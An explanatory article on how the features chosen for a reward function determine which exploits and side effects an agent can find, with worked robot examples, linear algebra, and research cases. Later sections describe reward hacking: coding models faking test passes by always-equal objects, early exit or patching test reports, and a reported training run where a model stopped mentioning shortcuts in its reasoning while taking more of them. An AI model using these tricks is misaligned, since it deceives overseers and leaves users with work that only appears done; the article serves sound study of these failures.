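# How the Choice of Features in a Reward Function Shapes Which Exploits Exist

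## What does it mean to write a reward over features?

Reinforcement learning trains a machine, called an agent, by scoring the outcomes of its actions. A reward function turns each outcome into a number, and a training algorithm adjusts the agent to increase the total. Walking robots and language models that answer medical questions both learn this way. Their reward functions almost always score a limited set of measurements, called features, rather than the whole situation. A feature might be a robot's speed, the kind of ground under its wheels or an item on an examiner's marking sheet. A reward function cannot penalise a difference that none of its features measures, so the choice of features largely determines which unwanted but high-scoring behaviours are available to the agent.

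### States, actions and returns

A household robot, for example, might carry cups from a kitchen counter to a table across the room, with a vase on the floor in between. This scene is adapted from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016), which introduces side effects with a robot that is rewarded only for moving a box and will probably knock over a vase of water in its path.

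The state is everything about the room that affects what happens next, such as where the robot stands, where each cup is, and whether the vase is whole. An action is a move the robot can make at a given moment, such as stepping left or releasing its gripper. A policy is a rule that determines which action the robot takes in each state. It may also assign probabilities to actions, so that the robot passes left of a chair seven times in ten. Running the policy from a starting state produces a trajectory, the sequence of states and actions that takes the robot from the counter to the table.

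A Markov decision process, the field's standard mathematical model, consists of states, actions, a reward function that assigns a number to each state, and probabilities for where each action leads. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and the action, not on how the robot got there.

The goal of training is to maximize the return, the total reward that a policy collects on average along its trajectories, rather than the immediate reward. Designers often discount later rewards. With a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, the return is the average of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, so at γ = 0.9 a reward ten steps away counts about a third as much as a reward now.

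### The feature map and the weights

A designer could in principle score every state by hand, but even a toy problem can have hundreds of thousands of states. If the robot can be in any of 100 floor cells, each of six cups can be on the counter, on the robot's tray, on the table or broken, and the vase can be whole or broken, there are 100 × 4⁶ × 2 = 819,200 states.

So the designer writes a feature map instead, a function φ that turns a state into a short list of numbers. For the cup robot, φ₁ could be 1 when a cup has just come down on the table, φ₂ could be 1 when a cup has just broken, and φ₃ could be 1 at every step, as a clock. A list of weights sets how much each feature is worth, and the reward is the weighted sum:

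R(s) = w₁φ₁(s) + w₂φ₂(s) + … + wₖφₖ(s), or w·φ(s) for short.

With weights of +10, −20 and −0.5 and no discounting, a 12-step trip that puts one cup on the table earns 10 − 0.5 × 12 = 4.

Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked with rewards of exactly this linear form. In their driving example one feature might record whether the car has just hit another and a second whether it is in the middle lane, while the weights fix the trade-off. Because the reward is a sum, the weights can move outside the average:

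average of Σ γᵗ w·φ(sₜ) = w · (average of Σ γᵗ φ(sₜ)) = w·μ(π).

The vector μ(π) holds the feature counts of the policy π, which are the expected totals of each feature along its trajectories. The return depends on the policy only through these k numbers.

Writing a reward over features can take far fewer numbers than writing one for each state. Abbeel and Ng tested their method on a 128 by 128 grid, which has 16,384 states, and described every reward on it with 64 features, one for each block of 16 by 16 cells. An engineer can also read a short list of weights and, if the robot dawdles, increase the weight given to time. Abbeel and Ng report that designers often arrive at a reward function by this kind of manual tweaking. They add that they drive competently but could not confidently write down the weights for driving well.

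Designers choose some features because they can measure them. The makers of a recommender system may care about their users' well-being, but engineers use clicks and watch time instead because well-being is hard to measure (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022, *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*).

A short feature list also helps when a machine has to learn the reward from people. In Abbeel and Ng's guarantee, the number of expert demonstrations that suffices grows roughly as k log k, where k is the number of features, and does not depend on the number of states. Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2022) explain more generally in *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* that a finite feature list shrinks the space of reward functions the machine has to search, so people need to show it less. But the chosen features also limit which rewards the machine can learn, and Bobu and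 colleagues stress that this holds however the features are combined, whether by a weighted sum or a neural network.

### Where features come from

Designers choose many features by hand. In *PhoneBot*, Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a small walking robot controlled by a smartphone, and its reward is a weighted sum of 27 terms. The term for matching the commanded velocity has a weight of 4. It equals 1 when the match is exact and drops to about 0.08 when the robot is off by half a metre per second. The term for a slipping foot has a weight of −10, and the term for rapid joint acceleration has a weight of only −0.000002. In *HULK*, Dang, Flores Alvarez and colleagues (2026) automate part of this work for a humanoid that carries heavy loads. People chose to track the robot's centre of mass, the rotation of its pelvis and its contact forces, but a predictive model of the loaded robot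 computes the target values. The reward grows as the robot comes closer to those targets.

A classifier or a sensor can supply a feature that no one knows how to write as a formula. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) consider a robot that has to cross open ground. Its sensors return 50 numbers for each patch of terrain, none of which stands for "grass". A designer can train a classifier to label each patch as target, dirt or grass, and then base the reward on the label. In their experiment, the rewards were +1 for target, +0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass. The classifier has only these three labels, so it also assigns one of them to any other kind of ground.

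Machines can also learn features from data. Bobu and colleagues had people teach a robot arm one feature at a time. To teach "distance from the laptop" to an arm carrying a cup, a person places the arm above the laptop and guides it away until the distance feels comfortable. The algorithm assumes that the feature falls steadily along the path, and fits a function to a few such paths. Developers often train language models without a list of features. A reward model learns from people's choices between pairs of answers, and whatever predicts those choices becomes, in effect, a feature. According to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026), these features can include an authoritative tone or neat formatting, because raters consistently approved of them.

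Finally, people or language models can write features as sentences. In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), a language model reads a reference answer to a medical or scientific question and writes a rubric of 7 to 20 criteria, each with a label such as "Essential" or "Pitfall". In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a second language model, the grader, marks each criterion 1 or 0 for an answer, and a weighted sum of the marks becomes the reward. The row of ones and zeros is the answer's feature vector, and the grader is the feature map. Unlike the walking robot's 27 terms, the criteria change with every question.

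### Choosing features and choosing weights

A designer who writes a linear reward chooses what to measure and how much each measurement counts, and either choice can go wrong on its own. In *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019) simulated a room where a vase stands between a robot and the purple door it has to reach. The features include the number of broken vases, but the robot's reward puts weight only on the purple door, so the robot walks straight over the vase.

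Changing one weight repairs the reward in that room. Shah and colleagues wrote an algorithm that infers weights from the state in which people have left a room. An unbroken vase in a room where someone has been walking suggests that the person took care not to break it, so the algorithm gives broken vases a negative weight and the robot goes around the vase. The cup robot's feature list has no entry for the vase, so no setting of its three weights can penalize breaking it, and an algorithm that only adjusts weights can't fix the problem.

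Pan and colleagues make the same distinction in their study of faulty rewards. They use "misweighting" for a reward that includes the right concerns but weights them wrongly, as when a traffic controller's reward includes both commute time and acceleration but penalises acceleration too lightly. They put rewards that measure the wrong things in other categories.

### True reward, proxy reward, exploit and side effect

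The true reward is the function that would score behaviour as the designer or user wants. Hardly anyone can write it down. Abbeel and Ng suggest that for driving it is perhaps the driver's "personal happiness", which nobody knows how to compute from the positions of cars. The agent therefore trains on a proxy reward, a function that someone was able to write or learn. Wang and colleagues call the proxy misspecified whenever it fails to preserve the true reward's order of preference. To study the gap, researchers write both functions themselves, train an agent on the proxy and then evaluate it on the true reward.

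Suppose the cup robot's owner gives delay and broken cups the same weights as the proxy, counts each delivered cup once, and also assigns −50 to a broken vase. The robot can walk round the vase in 12 steps or through it in 8.

| Route | Cups on table | Steps | Vase | Proxy return | True return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round the vase | 1 | 12 | whole | 4 | 4 |
| Through the vase | 1 | 8 | broken | 6 | −44 |

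A side effect is a harmful change in something the proxy reward does not include, such as the broken vase. An exploit is behaviour that raises the proxy reward while lowering the true reward. The short route is an exploit because it raises the proxy return by 2 and lowers the true return by 48.

Side effects and exploits overlap, but each can occur without the other. If the robot hits the vase with its elbow and saves no time by doing so, that is a side effect but not an exploit. The robot can also exploit its reward without harming anything outside the feature list. Once a cup is on the table, the robot can repeatedly lift it and set it down again, taking two steps each time. Each cycle earns a proxy reward of 10 − 1 = 9, while the owner still has one cup and waits longer for the next. Amodei and colleagues describe a similar exploit, in which a cleaning robot makes new messes because it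 earns reward for cleaning them up. They use "reward hacking" for this kind of gaming and treat side effects as a separate problem. Later papers often use the term more broadly.

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, turned the wider sense into mathematics. Write J(π) for the return of a policy π. A proxy and a true reward are "hackable" if there are two policies π and π′ such that

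J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′).

Moving from π to π′ is then an exploit, even if neither policy is the best available under the proxy. Skalse and colleagues chose this definition because training seldom finds the best policy, and an agent can do damage while its proxy reward is still rising.

### What the reward measures and what the agent observes

The features in a reward function can differ from the inputs to the agent's policy. The phone-driven robot of Hou and colleagues chooses its movements from 52 numbers, including gyroscope readings, joint positions and the velocity it has been told to reach. The phone can't supply the robot's actual forward velocity or detect contact between its feet and the floor, so neither is an input to the policy, but the reward scores both velocity and foot slip. This is possible because training takes place in a simulator, where the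 robot's full state is available, and the trained robot doesn't need the reward to walk. Dang and colleagues make the same separation in their problem statement, where the reward R(s, a) is a function of the state and the action, while the policy π(a | o) depends only on an observation o.

A policy can also observe things that its reward leaves out. A cup robot with a good camera can see the vase and use that information to plan the quickest path through it. In a traffic simulation by Pan and colleagues, the policy receives the position and speed of every car it controls, including any car stuck on a slip road. The reward, however, is the average speed of the traffic, with no separate term for a stranded driver.

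Sometimes a designer computes the reward from the agent's own sensors. This allows further exploits, because an agent that controls its sensors can partly control its reward. In an example from Amodei and colleagues, a robot rewarded for seeing no mess can earn that reward by closing its eyes.

Giving a policy better observations does not change which features its reward includes. Pan and colleagues tested the effect of better observations in a simulated epidemic, where a policy tightens or relaxes social distancing. The proxy reward counted infections and the severity of the restrictions, and the true reward also included the restrictions' political cost. The policy saw only test results, so the experimenters raised the testing rate to give it a clearer view of the epidemic. The proxy reward stayed about the same, and the true reward fell slightly.

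## Why does a reward leave free whatever its features cannot see?

Under a linear reward, a policy π earns the return w·μ(π). If a second policy π′ has the same feature counts, then for every list of weights w,

w·μ(π) − w·μ(π′) = w·(μ(π) − μ(π′)) = 0.

Two policies with the same feature counts earn the same return, whatever weights the designer gives the features. The converse also holds. If two policies earn the same return under every weighting, they do so when one feature has weight 1 and the rest have weight 0. Each policy's return is then its count of that feature, so the two counts are equal, and the same argument works for each feature in turn.

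Abbeel and Ng extend this to counts that nearly match. If the feature counts of two policies are within a distance ε of each other, and the absolute values of the weights sum to at most 1, the policies' returns differ by at most ε. An apprentice can therefore perform as well as an expert by matching the expert's feature counts, without knowing the expert's weights. But the guarantee covers only the listed features, so the apprentice and expert can differ in anything else as much as the environment allows.

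Feature counts are also averages, so they hide variation. A robot that delivers eight cups on half of all days and none on the other half has the same average cup count as a robot that delivers four every day. Someone who expects four guests each evening would not consider the two robots equally good, but a reward that is linear in the number of cups scores them the same.

### Rewards that are not weighted sums

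A designer can replace the weighted sum with any function g of the feature values, such as a threshold or a neural network. This can separate some behaviours that the weighted sum scores the same. For example, a cart that travels at 1 metre per second half the time and 3 the other half has the same average speed as a cart that holds steady at 2, but its average squared speed is 5 rather than 4.

No choice of g can separate two states that agree on every feature. Write d_π(z) for the expected discounted number of steps that policy π spends in states with the combination of feature values z. Then

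return of π = Σ g(z) d_π(z), summed over all combinations z.

If two policies make equal discounted visits to each combination of feature values, they earn equal returns under every g. Skalse and colleagues write the return as the sum, over all states and actions, of the reward multiplied by the discounted visits. Grouping the states that share feature values gives the formula above.

### The directions that go unscored

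Matrix notation shows how much a linear reward leaves out. List the discounted visits to each state in a column d_π, and write the features as a matrix Φ with one row per feature and one column per state. The feature counts are then μ(π) = Φd_π, and two policies tie under every weighting exactly when

Φ(d_π − d_π′) = 0.

The null space of Φ is the set of vectors that Φ maps to zero. Each one describes a way to shift visits between states without changing any feature count. Abbeel and Ng's grid has 16,384 cells and one feature for each of its 64 blocks, so the null space has 16,384 − 64 = 16,320 dimensions. One such shift moves a visit from one cell to another in the same block. If one of those cells contained a pond, no setting of the 64 weights could keep the agent out of the pond and still reward it for the rest of the block. Each new feature adds a row to Φ and removes at most one dimension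 from the null space.

Haug, Tschiatschek and Singla (2018), in *Teaching Inverse Reinforcement Learners via Features and Demonstrations*, use the same idea to compare two feature lists. A teacher knows the true features φ(s), while a learner receives only Aφ(s), where the matrix A might drop some of them. Their smallest example is a corridor of five cells with true rewards of −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1 from left to right. The learner's only feature is whether the agent is in the middle cell. The best policy goes straight to the right end and then steps back and forth between the last two cells. The mirror-image policy does the same on the left. If all starting cells are equally likely, both policies pass through the middle equally often, so the learner cannot tell them apart, even though the true return of one is the negative of the other's.

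Haug and colleagues measure the danger with a number they call the teaching risk. They scale the true weights to length 1, project them onto the null space of A and take the length of the result. A teaching risk of 0 means the learner's features capture everything the true reward depends on. In the corridor it is 1, the maximum, because the one cell the learner can detect has a true weight of zero. Adding a feature for the rightmost cell lowers it to about 0.77. When a learner matches the teacher's counts on the features it has, their true returns differ by at most the teaching risk times the distance between their true feature counts.

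### What the agent can reach

A direction in the null space causes harm only if the agent can move along it. A vase on a shelf above the robot's reach is also missing from the feature list, but no policy breaks it. The teaching risk does not reflect what the agent can reach, since it depends only on the weights and the matrix. The agent's abilities affect the bound through its other factor, the distance between feature counts.

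The dynamics, meaning the rules for where each action leads, always prevent an agent from visiting cells in arbitrary proportions, because it has to arrive in each one from somewhere. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) shows that the visit counts of all possible policies fit in a space of at most |S|(|A| − 1) dimensions, where |S| is the number of states and |A| the number of actions. With four moves in each of Abbeel and Ng's cells, there are 65,536 pairs of state and action, and the bound is 49,152 dimensions. That still leaves far more freedom than 64 features can control.

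A reward can protect a vase that is missing from its feature list if, in that particular room, the robot cannot break the vase without changing something the reward measures. For example, if the only way to break the vase were to drop a cup on it, and the cup always broke too, the existing penalty for broken cups would protect the vase.

*Successor Feature Sets* (2021) plots the feature counts that policies can achieve from one cell of a nine-cell grid with two features. They form a pentagon, and each corner corresponds to the best policy under some choice of reward weights. If the grid also contained a vase that neither feature measured, a policy that broke it and a policy that spared it could have the same feature counts.

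### Three routes past a vase

Suppose a robot has three ways to cross a room that contains a vase. Route A takes 10 seconds and leaves the vase intact, route B takes 10 seconds and breaks it, and route C takes 9 seconds and breaks it. The designer's reward is minus the number of seconds. The owner would score time the same way but would also subtract 20 for a broken vase.

| Route | Seconds | Vase | Reward for time only | True score |
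|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | whole | −10 | −10 |
| B | 10 | broken | −10 | −30 |
| C | 9 | broken | −9 | −29 |

The reward ranks A and B equally and C higher. Doubling the time penalty gives −20, −20 and −18, which keeps the same order. Even a negative penalty, which would reward the robot for taking longer, leaves A and B tied. No weight on time can separate them, because both take the same number of seconds.

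If the designer adds a feature that equals 1 when the vase is broken, with a penalty p, the scores become −10 for A, −10 − p for B and −9 − p for C. Any positive penalty puts A ahead of B, but A beats C only if p is greater than 1. With a penalty of 0.5, the robot still takes route C, because saving a second adds 1 to its score and breaking the vase subtracts only 0.5. The designer does not need to know that the vase is worth 20 to choose a penalty that works here, but a penalty of 2 would fail in a room where breaking the vase saved 5 seconds.

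### Ties and trades

A and B earn the same reward, so chance or some detail of the training process determines whether the robot breaks the vase. The robot might keep whichever route it tried first. If the software picks the first action on its list whenever two score equally, the vase's survival could depend on whether the programmer listed "left" before "right". Haug and colleagues make the same point about their corridor, where the teacher cannot control which of the two mirror-image policies the learner adopts. They suggest that the teacher demonstrate a less ambitious policy, one that goes to the middle and then alternates between the third and fourth cells. Its mirror image is also bad, but less bad than the mirror image of the best policy.

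Choosing C over A saves the robot one second but loses the owner a vase. The two options differ in both time and the vase, and the reward scores only the time. A and B differ only in the vase, which the reward's features don't capture, so they tie. A better training algorithm therefore doesn't make B more likely than A, but it does make the robot more likely to find C and keep choosing it. Under Skalse and colleagues' definition, only the trade of the vase for time counts as hacking, because the definition excludes ties.

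A small difference can break a tie, however. If a rug slows route A by a tenth of a second, B becomes faster, and the robot saves time by breaking the vase. A rug on route B would have protected the vase instead. But the two outcomes are not equally likely once the robot can search among many routes. Sparing the vase is a constraint, and removing a constraint can never make the best available time longer. The fastest route is therefore at least as fast as the fastest route that spares the vase, and it is often faster.

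Haug and colleagues prove a stronger result for a special case. Suppose the feature counts that policies can reach form a region with a smooth boundary, like a disc. If the teaching risk is above zero, the truly best policy is suboptimal under every reward the learner can write, except one that scores everything zero. Each point on a smooth boundary is best for only one direction of reward, so leaving out a relevant feature always moves the optimum, and a trade is always available. With finitely many states and actions, though, the region has corners, and a corner can stay optimal while the direction of the reward changes. If route C did not exist, A would still be among the best routes for a reward that counted only time. Later theorems address how much damage a trade can do.

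### Do unscored variables go to extremes?

The computer scientist Stuart Russell (2014) warned about omitted variables in *Of myths and moonshine*, a short comment for the website Edge. If a system optimises a function of n variables but the objective depends on only k of them, he wrote, it "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". He compared the result to the story of King Midas, who got exactly what he asked for.

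A variable that the reward omits goes to an extreme when the environment links it to something the reward does score and pushing it further keeps raising the reward. Suppose a robot has to cover 10 metres, its motor allows up to 2 metres per second, and its reward is minus the time taken. The reward includes neither the robot's speed nor the colour of the light on its back. Speed goes to its maximum because going faster saves time. The colour has no effect on time, so nothing pushes it towards any value.

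*Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, asks whether a modest goal avoids the problem. A factory system that must make as many widgets as possible has an obvious use for extreme measures, but a system that must make exactly 15 might seem to have none. The essay gives the system the reward −(v − 15)², where v is the number of widgets made. On average, this equals

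−(variance of v) − (average of v − 15)².

Ordinary work brings the average to 15, but chance events still make production vary, and the system can earn more reward by suppressing that variation. The essay suggests that the system might build excess capacity, take over its suppliers or remove people who could interfere. The algebra is correct, and it shows that a moderate target can still reward unusual control. If production has a variance of 9, perfect control adds at most 9 points per round. Whether the system does anything drastic depends on which actions are available to it, since a controller that can only adjust the speed of a conveyor belt cannot take over a supplier.

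*AGI is likely to be cautious*, a post about artificial general intelligence, objects to Russell's remark. It argues that a highly intelligent system would know how little it understood about the universe, so it would hesitate to make extreme or irreversible changes. In the comments, its author adds that a real agent can't set variables freely, because many states of the world can't be reached from others.

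The point about reachability is sound, and the same limit protects a vase on a high shelf. The argument from caution is weaker. An agent that is unsure of the future has reason to preserve whatever might later help it earn reward, but this gives it no reason to preserve a vase that can't affect the agent's time. One commenter also objects that the post never considers whether gathering information could itself push variables to extremes. The post concludes that such caution probably does not make human survival more likely.

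Amodei and colleagues come close to separating the two cases in their discussion of side effects. They write that an objective focused on one aspect of a large environment may "implicitly express indifference over other aspects of the environment". That describes the tie between A and B. They then warn that an agent might cause major disruption for "even a tiny advantage" in its task, which is a trade like taking route C to save one second. Indifference leads to disruption because the reward subtracts nothing for a broken vase, so any gain from breaking it raises the total.

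They also argue that side effects are likely to be harmful on average, because the existing state of a room or an office may already reflect what people want. If so, ties are a concern, because leaving the vase to chance would tend to make things worse.

### Merging states when the reward is already known

Reinforcement learning has a well-developed theory of ignoring details safely, called state abstraction, which merges states into groups so that an agent has less to learn. Abel (2020), in *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning*, lists three requirements for a good abstraction: it should preserve the ability to represent near-optimal behaviour, be efficient to construct, and reduce the time needed for learning or planning. Abel studies kinds of approximate merging for which the best policy in the simplified problem is guaranteed to lose only a limited amount of value in the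 original one.

The guarantee requires a reward in the original problem. In the three-route room, suppose the designer already has the owner's true reward and wants to merge the states where the vase is whole with those where it is broken. A robot planning in the merged problem can't take the vase into account, so it chooses route C. In the original problem, route C scores −29 and route A scores −10, so the designer can see that the merge is a bad one because it lowers the score by 19 points.

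If the original reward counts only seconds, the same merging passes the test perfectly, with Route C scoring −9 both before and after. The same is true whenever a designer writes the reward over merged states from the start. Every state in a group then has the same reward by construction, so comparing the merged states with the reward can't show that the merging lost something important.

Devidze (2024), in *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, also writes rewards over simplified features, but does so to speed up learning on tasks that already have a reward. In one environment, an agent has to collect a key and carry it to a goal, and the new reward depends on simple facts such as whether the agent has the key and whether it is at the goal. A teacher who knows the best policies under the original reward can check whether the new reward still leads to one of them. The designer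 who counted only seconds can't make this check, because the owner's 20-point penalty for the vase was never written down.

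## Which fault in the features produces which exploit?

A reward can fail to separate two outcomes because the designer left something out, measured it too roughly, measured something else instead, measured it in only some places, or trusted an instrument that can give a false reading. These faults look alike in the algebra, because each lets the agent trade something the reward doesn't score for something it does. But they lead to different behaviour, so a designer who knows which fault a reward has can make a fair guess at the exploit. The table illustrates all five with the cup-carrying robot.

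| Fault | Example | Exploit to expect |
|---|---|---|
| Omitted feature | The reward has no term for the vase | The agent gives up the unmeasured thing for a measured gain: the robot drives through the vase to save time |
| Coarse feature | "Cup on table" is 1 for an upright cup and for a cup on its side | The agent takes the cheapest version that counts: the robot tips the cups off its tray |
| Stand-in feature | An empty counter counts as a delivery | The agent produces the sign without the thing: the robot sweeps the cups into the sink |
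| Region or period too small | Breakages count only near the counter | The agent lets the harm happen out of range: the robot is careful by the counter and careless elsewhere |
| Sensor or classifier open to false readings | A scale under the table registers the weight of each cup | The agent triggers the sensor directly: the robot leans on the table |

Some of these faults overlap. A stand-in feature always comes with an omission, since the designer uses it in place of something the reward doesn't measure. Pan and colleagues therefore sort faulty features into only two categories. They call the fault "ontological" when the reward captures a concern through the wrong quantity or misses it altogether, and "scope" when the reward measures the right quantity over too small an area or too short a time.

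### Omitted features

In Pan and colleagues' epidemic simulation, the proxy reward covered health and the economy but not the political cost of social-distancing rules. Larger neural networks learned to tighten the rules earlier than smaller ones. Stopping an outbreak early kept intensive-care use low and the rules mild on average, so both measured costs stayed low. But it meant imposing strict rules when the public could see few signs of illness, which Pan and colleagues expect to provoke unrest. The true reward, which includes this political cost, therefore fell.

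They found a similar pattern in a simulated patient with type 1 diabetes. Every five minutes, a policy read the patient's blood sugar and chose a dose of insulin. The proxy reward measured medical risk, while the true reward measured the expected cost of treatment, including hospital visits. Policies with larger networks lowered the risk of dangerously low blood sugar but used more insulin. At the study's prices of $1,350 for an emergency visit and $0.32 for a unit of insulin, their treatment cost more overall.

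Both results depend on what the experimenters put in the true reward. A patient with good insurance might prefer the larger network's treatment, and a health official might prefer the early restrictions. The experiments show that the agent sacrifices whatever the reward leaves out, but not that the omitted concern should have taken priority.

### Coarse features

In *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, Popov, Heess and colleagues (2017) trained a simulated robot arm to pick up a Lego Duplo brick and stack it on another. When only the finished stack was rewarded, the arm learned nothing, because random movements almost never produce a stack. The researchers therefore added partial rewards. At each step, the arm could receive a reward of 0.125 for having its fingers close to the brick, 0.25 once the brick was at least 3 cm above the table, and 1 once it had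 stacked the bricks.

In describing the reward, the researchers wrote that a brick can be 3 cm up only if the arm is holding it, but they found an exception during the design work. The arm flipped the brick over and collected the grasping reward, because the code measured the height from "the wrong reference point on the brick". *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) identifies that point as the underside, which is on top when the brick lies upside down. The underside can be at the same height whether the brick is in the gripper or on its back, and flipping the brick is much easier than grasping and lifting it.

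Popov and colleagues gave a fixed reward whenever the brick's underside was above 3 cm, so the arm gained nothing from lifting it higher, though retellings often describe a reward that grows with height. Flipping the brick was also not the best policy under the proxy. An episode lasts 150 steps, so a brick flipped at the very start would earn at most 0.25 × 150 = 37.5 from the grasping term, whereas policies that stacked reliably earned more than 100. Training led to flipping because it was easier to find than stacking.

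The same paper lists a second failure of this kind. Some grasps earned the grasping reward but held the brick in a way that made stacking impossible, and the feature gave them the same value as good grasps. The terrain classifier of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues has this fault too, since none of its three labels is for lava. Popov and colleagues corrected their reward as they found the failures, and their final policy stacked the bricks in 95.5% of 1,000 trials.

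### Stand-in features

In the video game CoastRunners, players race boats around a course and score points by hitting targets along the route. The score does not directly reward progress around the course, but OpenAI researchers assumed it would reflect the goal of finishing the race and trained an agent on it. *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) reports that the agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a circle and repeatedly knock over three targets just as they reappeared. The agent caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but it scored on average 20% more than human players.

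A player who is trying to win the race makes progress while hitting targets, so hitting targets was a reasonable proxy for progress. The agent had no incentive to race, and in the lagoon it could hit targets without making progress.

Pan and colleagues built a stand-in of this kind into their traffic simulation. Cars from a slip road join a highway, where pre-programmed drivers control most of the traffic and the trained policy controls the rest. The proxy replaced commute time, one part of the true reward, with average speed. Small networks learned to merge their cars, which slowed highway traffic a little. Larger networks stopped their cars on the slip road and left them there.

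A made-up example shows why this earns more reward. Suppose 20 cars are driving at 30 metres per second on 1,500 metres of highway while one car waits to merge, and its merging would slow every car to 25.

- If the car merges, the average speed of the 21 cars is 25 metres per second and the average trip takes 60 seconds.
- If the car stays put, the average speed is (20 × 30 + 0) / 21, or about 28.6. After it has waited ten minutes, the average time spent travelling or waiting is about 76 seconds and still rising.

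A stopped car can lower the average speed only by its own share, because a speed can't drop below zero, but its passengers' wait can grow without limit.

Agents can exploit a proxy reward even when it correlates with the true reward. Pan and colleagues measured this correlation over 30 runs of a policy, once near the start of training and once when the proxy reward was at its highest. The correlation was usually lower after training, but in most cases it was still clearly positive, and the agents exploited the proxy anyway. Only the average-speed reward showed a negative correlation. The most strongly correlated pairs showed no exploits, so checking a proxy on ordinary behaviour does give some protection.

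Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of trouble. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to this reasoning. Mentioning a shortcut then became a proxy for taking one, so the model could avoid the penalty by not mentioning it.

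Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), reports that words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning over the run, while signs of shortcuts in its solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, every 100 at the start became 126 by the end. Shortcuts the model didn't mention would have risen from about 11 to 46, while those it mentioned would have fallen from about 89 to 80. A monitor that counted suspicious words would have recorded an improvement even though the model was taking more shortcuts.

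In a comparable run after Google had removed the reasoning from view, such words stayed about as frequent as before, which suggests that the penalty was the cause. But the evidence comes from one small run that was not part of any production model. Dragan and Popa cite it as an example of why Google does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

### Regions and periods that are too small

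A city that can't afford to measure traffic everywhere might measure it only on highways. Pan and colleagues point out that this could push congestion onto local streets. Traffic speed may be a good feature, but here it covers too little of the road network.

The researchers tested a version of this fault in the merging simulation, using a reward that measured speed only near the merge. A policy can score well on this reward by keeping that stretch clear, even if cars have to wait elsewhere. The true reward fell suddenly as the networks grew. For a later experiment, one of the researchers labelled policies from networks of different sizes by their true reward and set aside the ambiguous ones. Of the remaining 16, the researcher judged 9 problematic.

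The period a feature covers can be too short in the same way. If the cup robot's reward counted breakages only until the robot left the room, the robot could save time by leaving a cup half over the edge of the table, where it could fall after the robot left.

### Sensors and classifiers open to false readings

Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind trained agents on a reward model learned from people's choices between pairs of short video clips. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) reports that a simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 such choices.

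The method failed on a grasping task when the robot placed its gripper between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be holding the object. The evaluators could not reliably judge depth from the video, and approved. The researchers solved the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easier to estimate.

The flipped brick and the misplaced gripper look similar but need different repairs. The brick's reference point really was 3 cm above the table, but the designers wrongly treated that height as proof of a grasp. The evaluators watching the video believed the gripper was holding the object when it wasn't, so OpenAI improved their view and left the task and the weights unchanged. A language model that grades written answers can misread them in much the same way, so rubrics have this problem too.

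### Programs that pass their tests

Many examples of these faults now come from coding models. Developers like to train these models on unit tests, which run a program on a given input and check the result, because a computer can score thousands of programs without human help. *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (2026) warns that models can hack such rewards unless designers build in safeguards.

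A set of tests can have two of the five faults at once. Its region is too small when the tests cover only a few of the inputs that a program might receive, because a program can then store the expected answers and be wrong on every other input. The test result is also a reading that a program can falsify. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) uses a definition that covers both faults, counting a coding answer as a hack if it hardcodes the tests or passes them in any other way without solving the task.

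*(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* gives examples of falsified readings. Its training environments were deliberately made vulnerable to three tricks. A program can return an object that counts as equal to anything, so every comparison with the right answer succeeds. It can exit with the success code before the tests have checked anything. It can also alter the testing software so that the report reads "passed".

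*Countdown-Code* (2026) measures how often models cheat on tasks with no planted trick. The researchers trained models in a small controlled environment where cheating was possible, then gave them more realistic coding tasks with visible tests, which determined the proxy reward, and hidden tests. Cheating became more common in every model. The rate was highest in Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a small open model, where 41% of the solutions that passed the visible tests were confirmed cheats after reinforcement learning.

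The researchers left out solutions that failed the visible tests, because otherwise a model too weak to pass any test would have appeared never to cheat. They also didn't treat failure on the hidden tests as proof of cheating, since an honest attempt can pass a few tests and still contain a mistake. A monitor therefore examined the solutions along with both sets of tests. The same problem arises when looking for exploits by comparing any proxy with a better measure, because a gap between the two can also come from plain error.

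### Nine faulty rewards compared

Researchers reported these cases because they noticed something odd, so we can't tell from them how often a given fault does harm. Pan and colleagues made the first systematic attempt to find out. They wrote nine faulty proxy rewards for four simulated environments (traffic, the epidemic, the diabetic patient and the Atari game Riverraid), trained agents on each proxy using neural networks of different sizes, and scored the agents on the true reward. The largest networks had between a hundred and ten thousand times as many parameters as the smallest.

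The true reward fell under five of the nine proxies. In four of those five, it fell suddenly as agents above a certain size switched to a different kind of behaviour. For example, the cars stopped merging.

| What was wrong with the proxy | Proxies | True reward fell | Sudden shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Features missing or replaced | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Region too small | 1 | 1 | 1 |

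One of the four rewards with wrong weights failed, compared with four of the five with wrong or restricted features. This is the expected pattern if features matter more than weights. A reward with the right features and slightly wrong weights still penalizes every kind of harm, but one with a missing feature doesn't penalize the harm that feature would measure.

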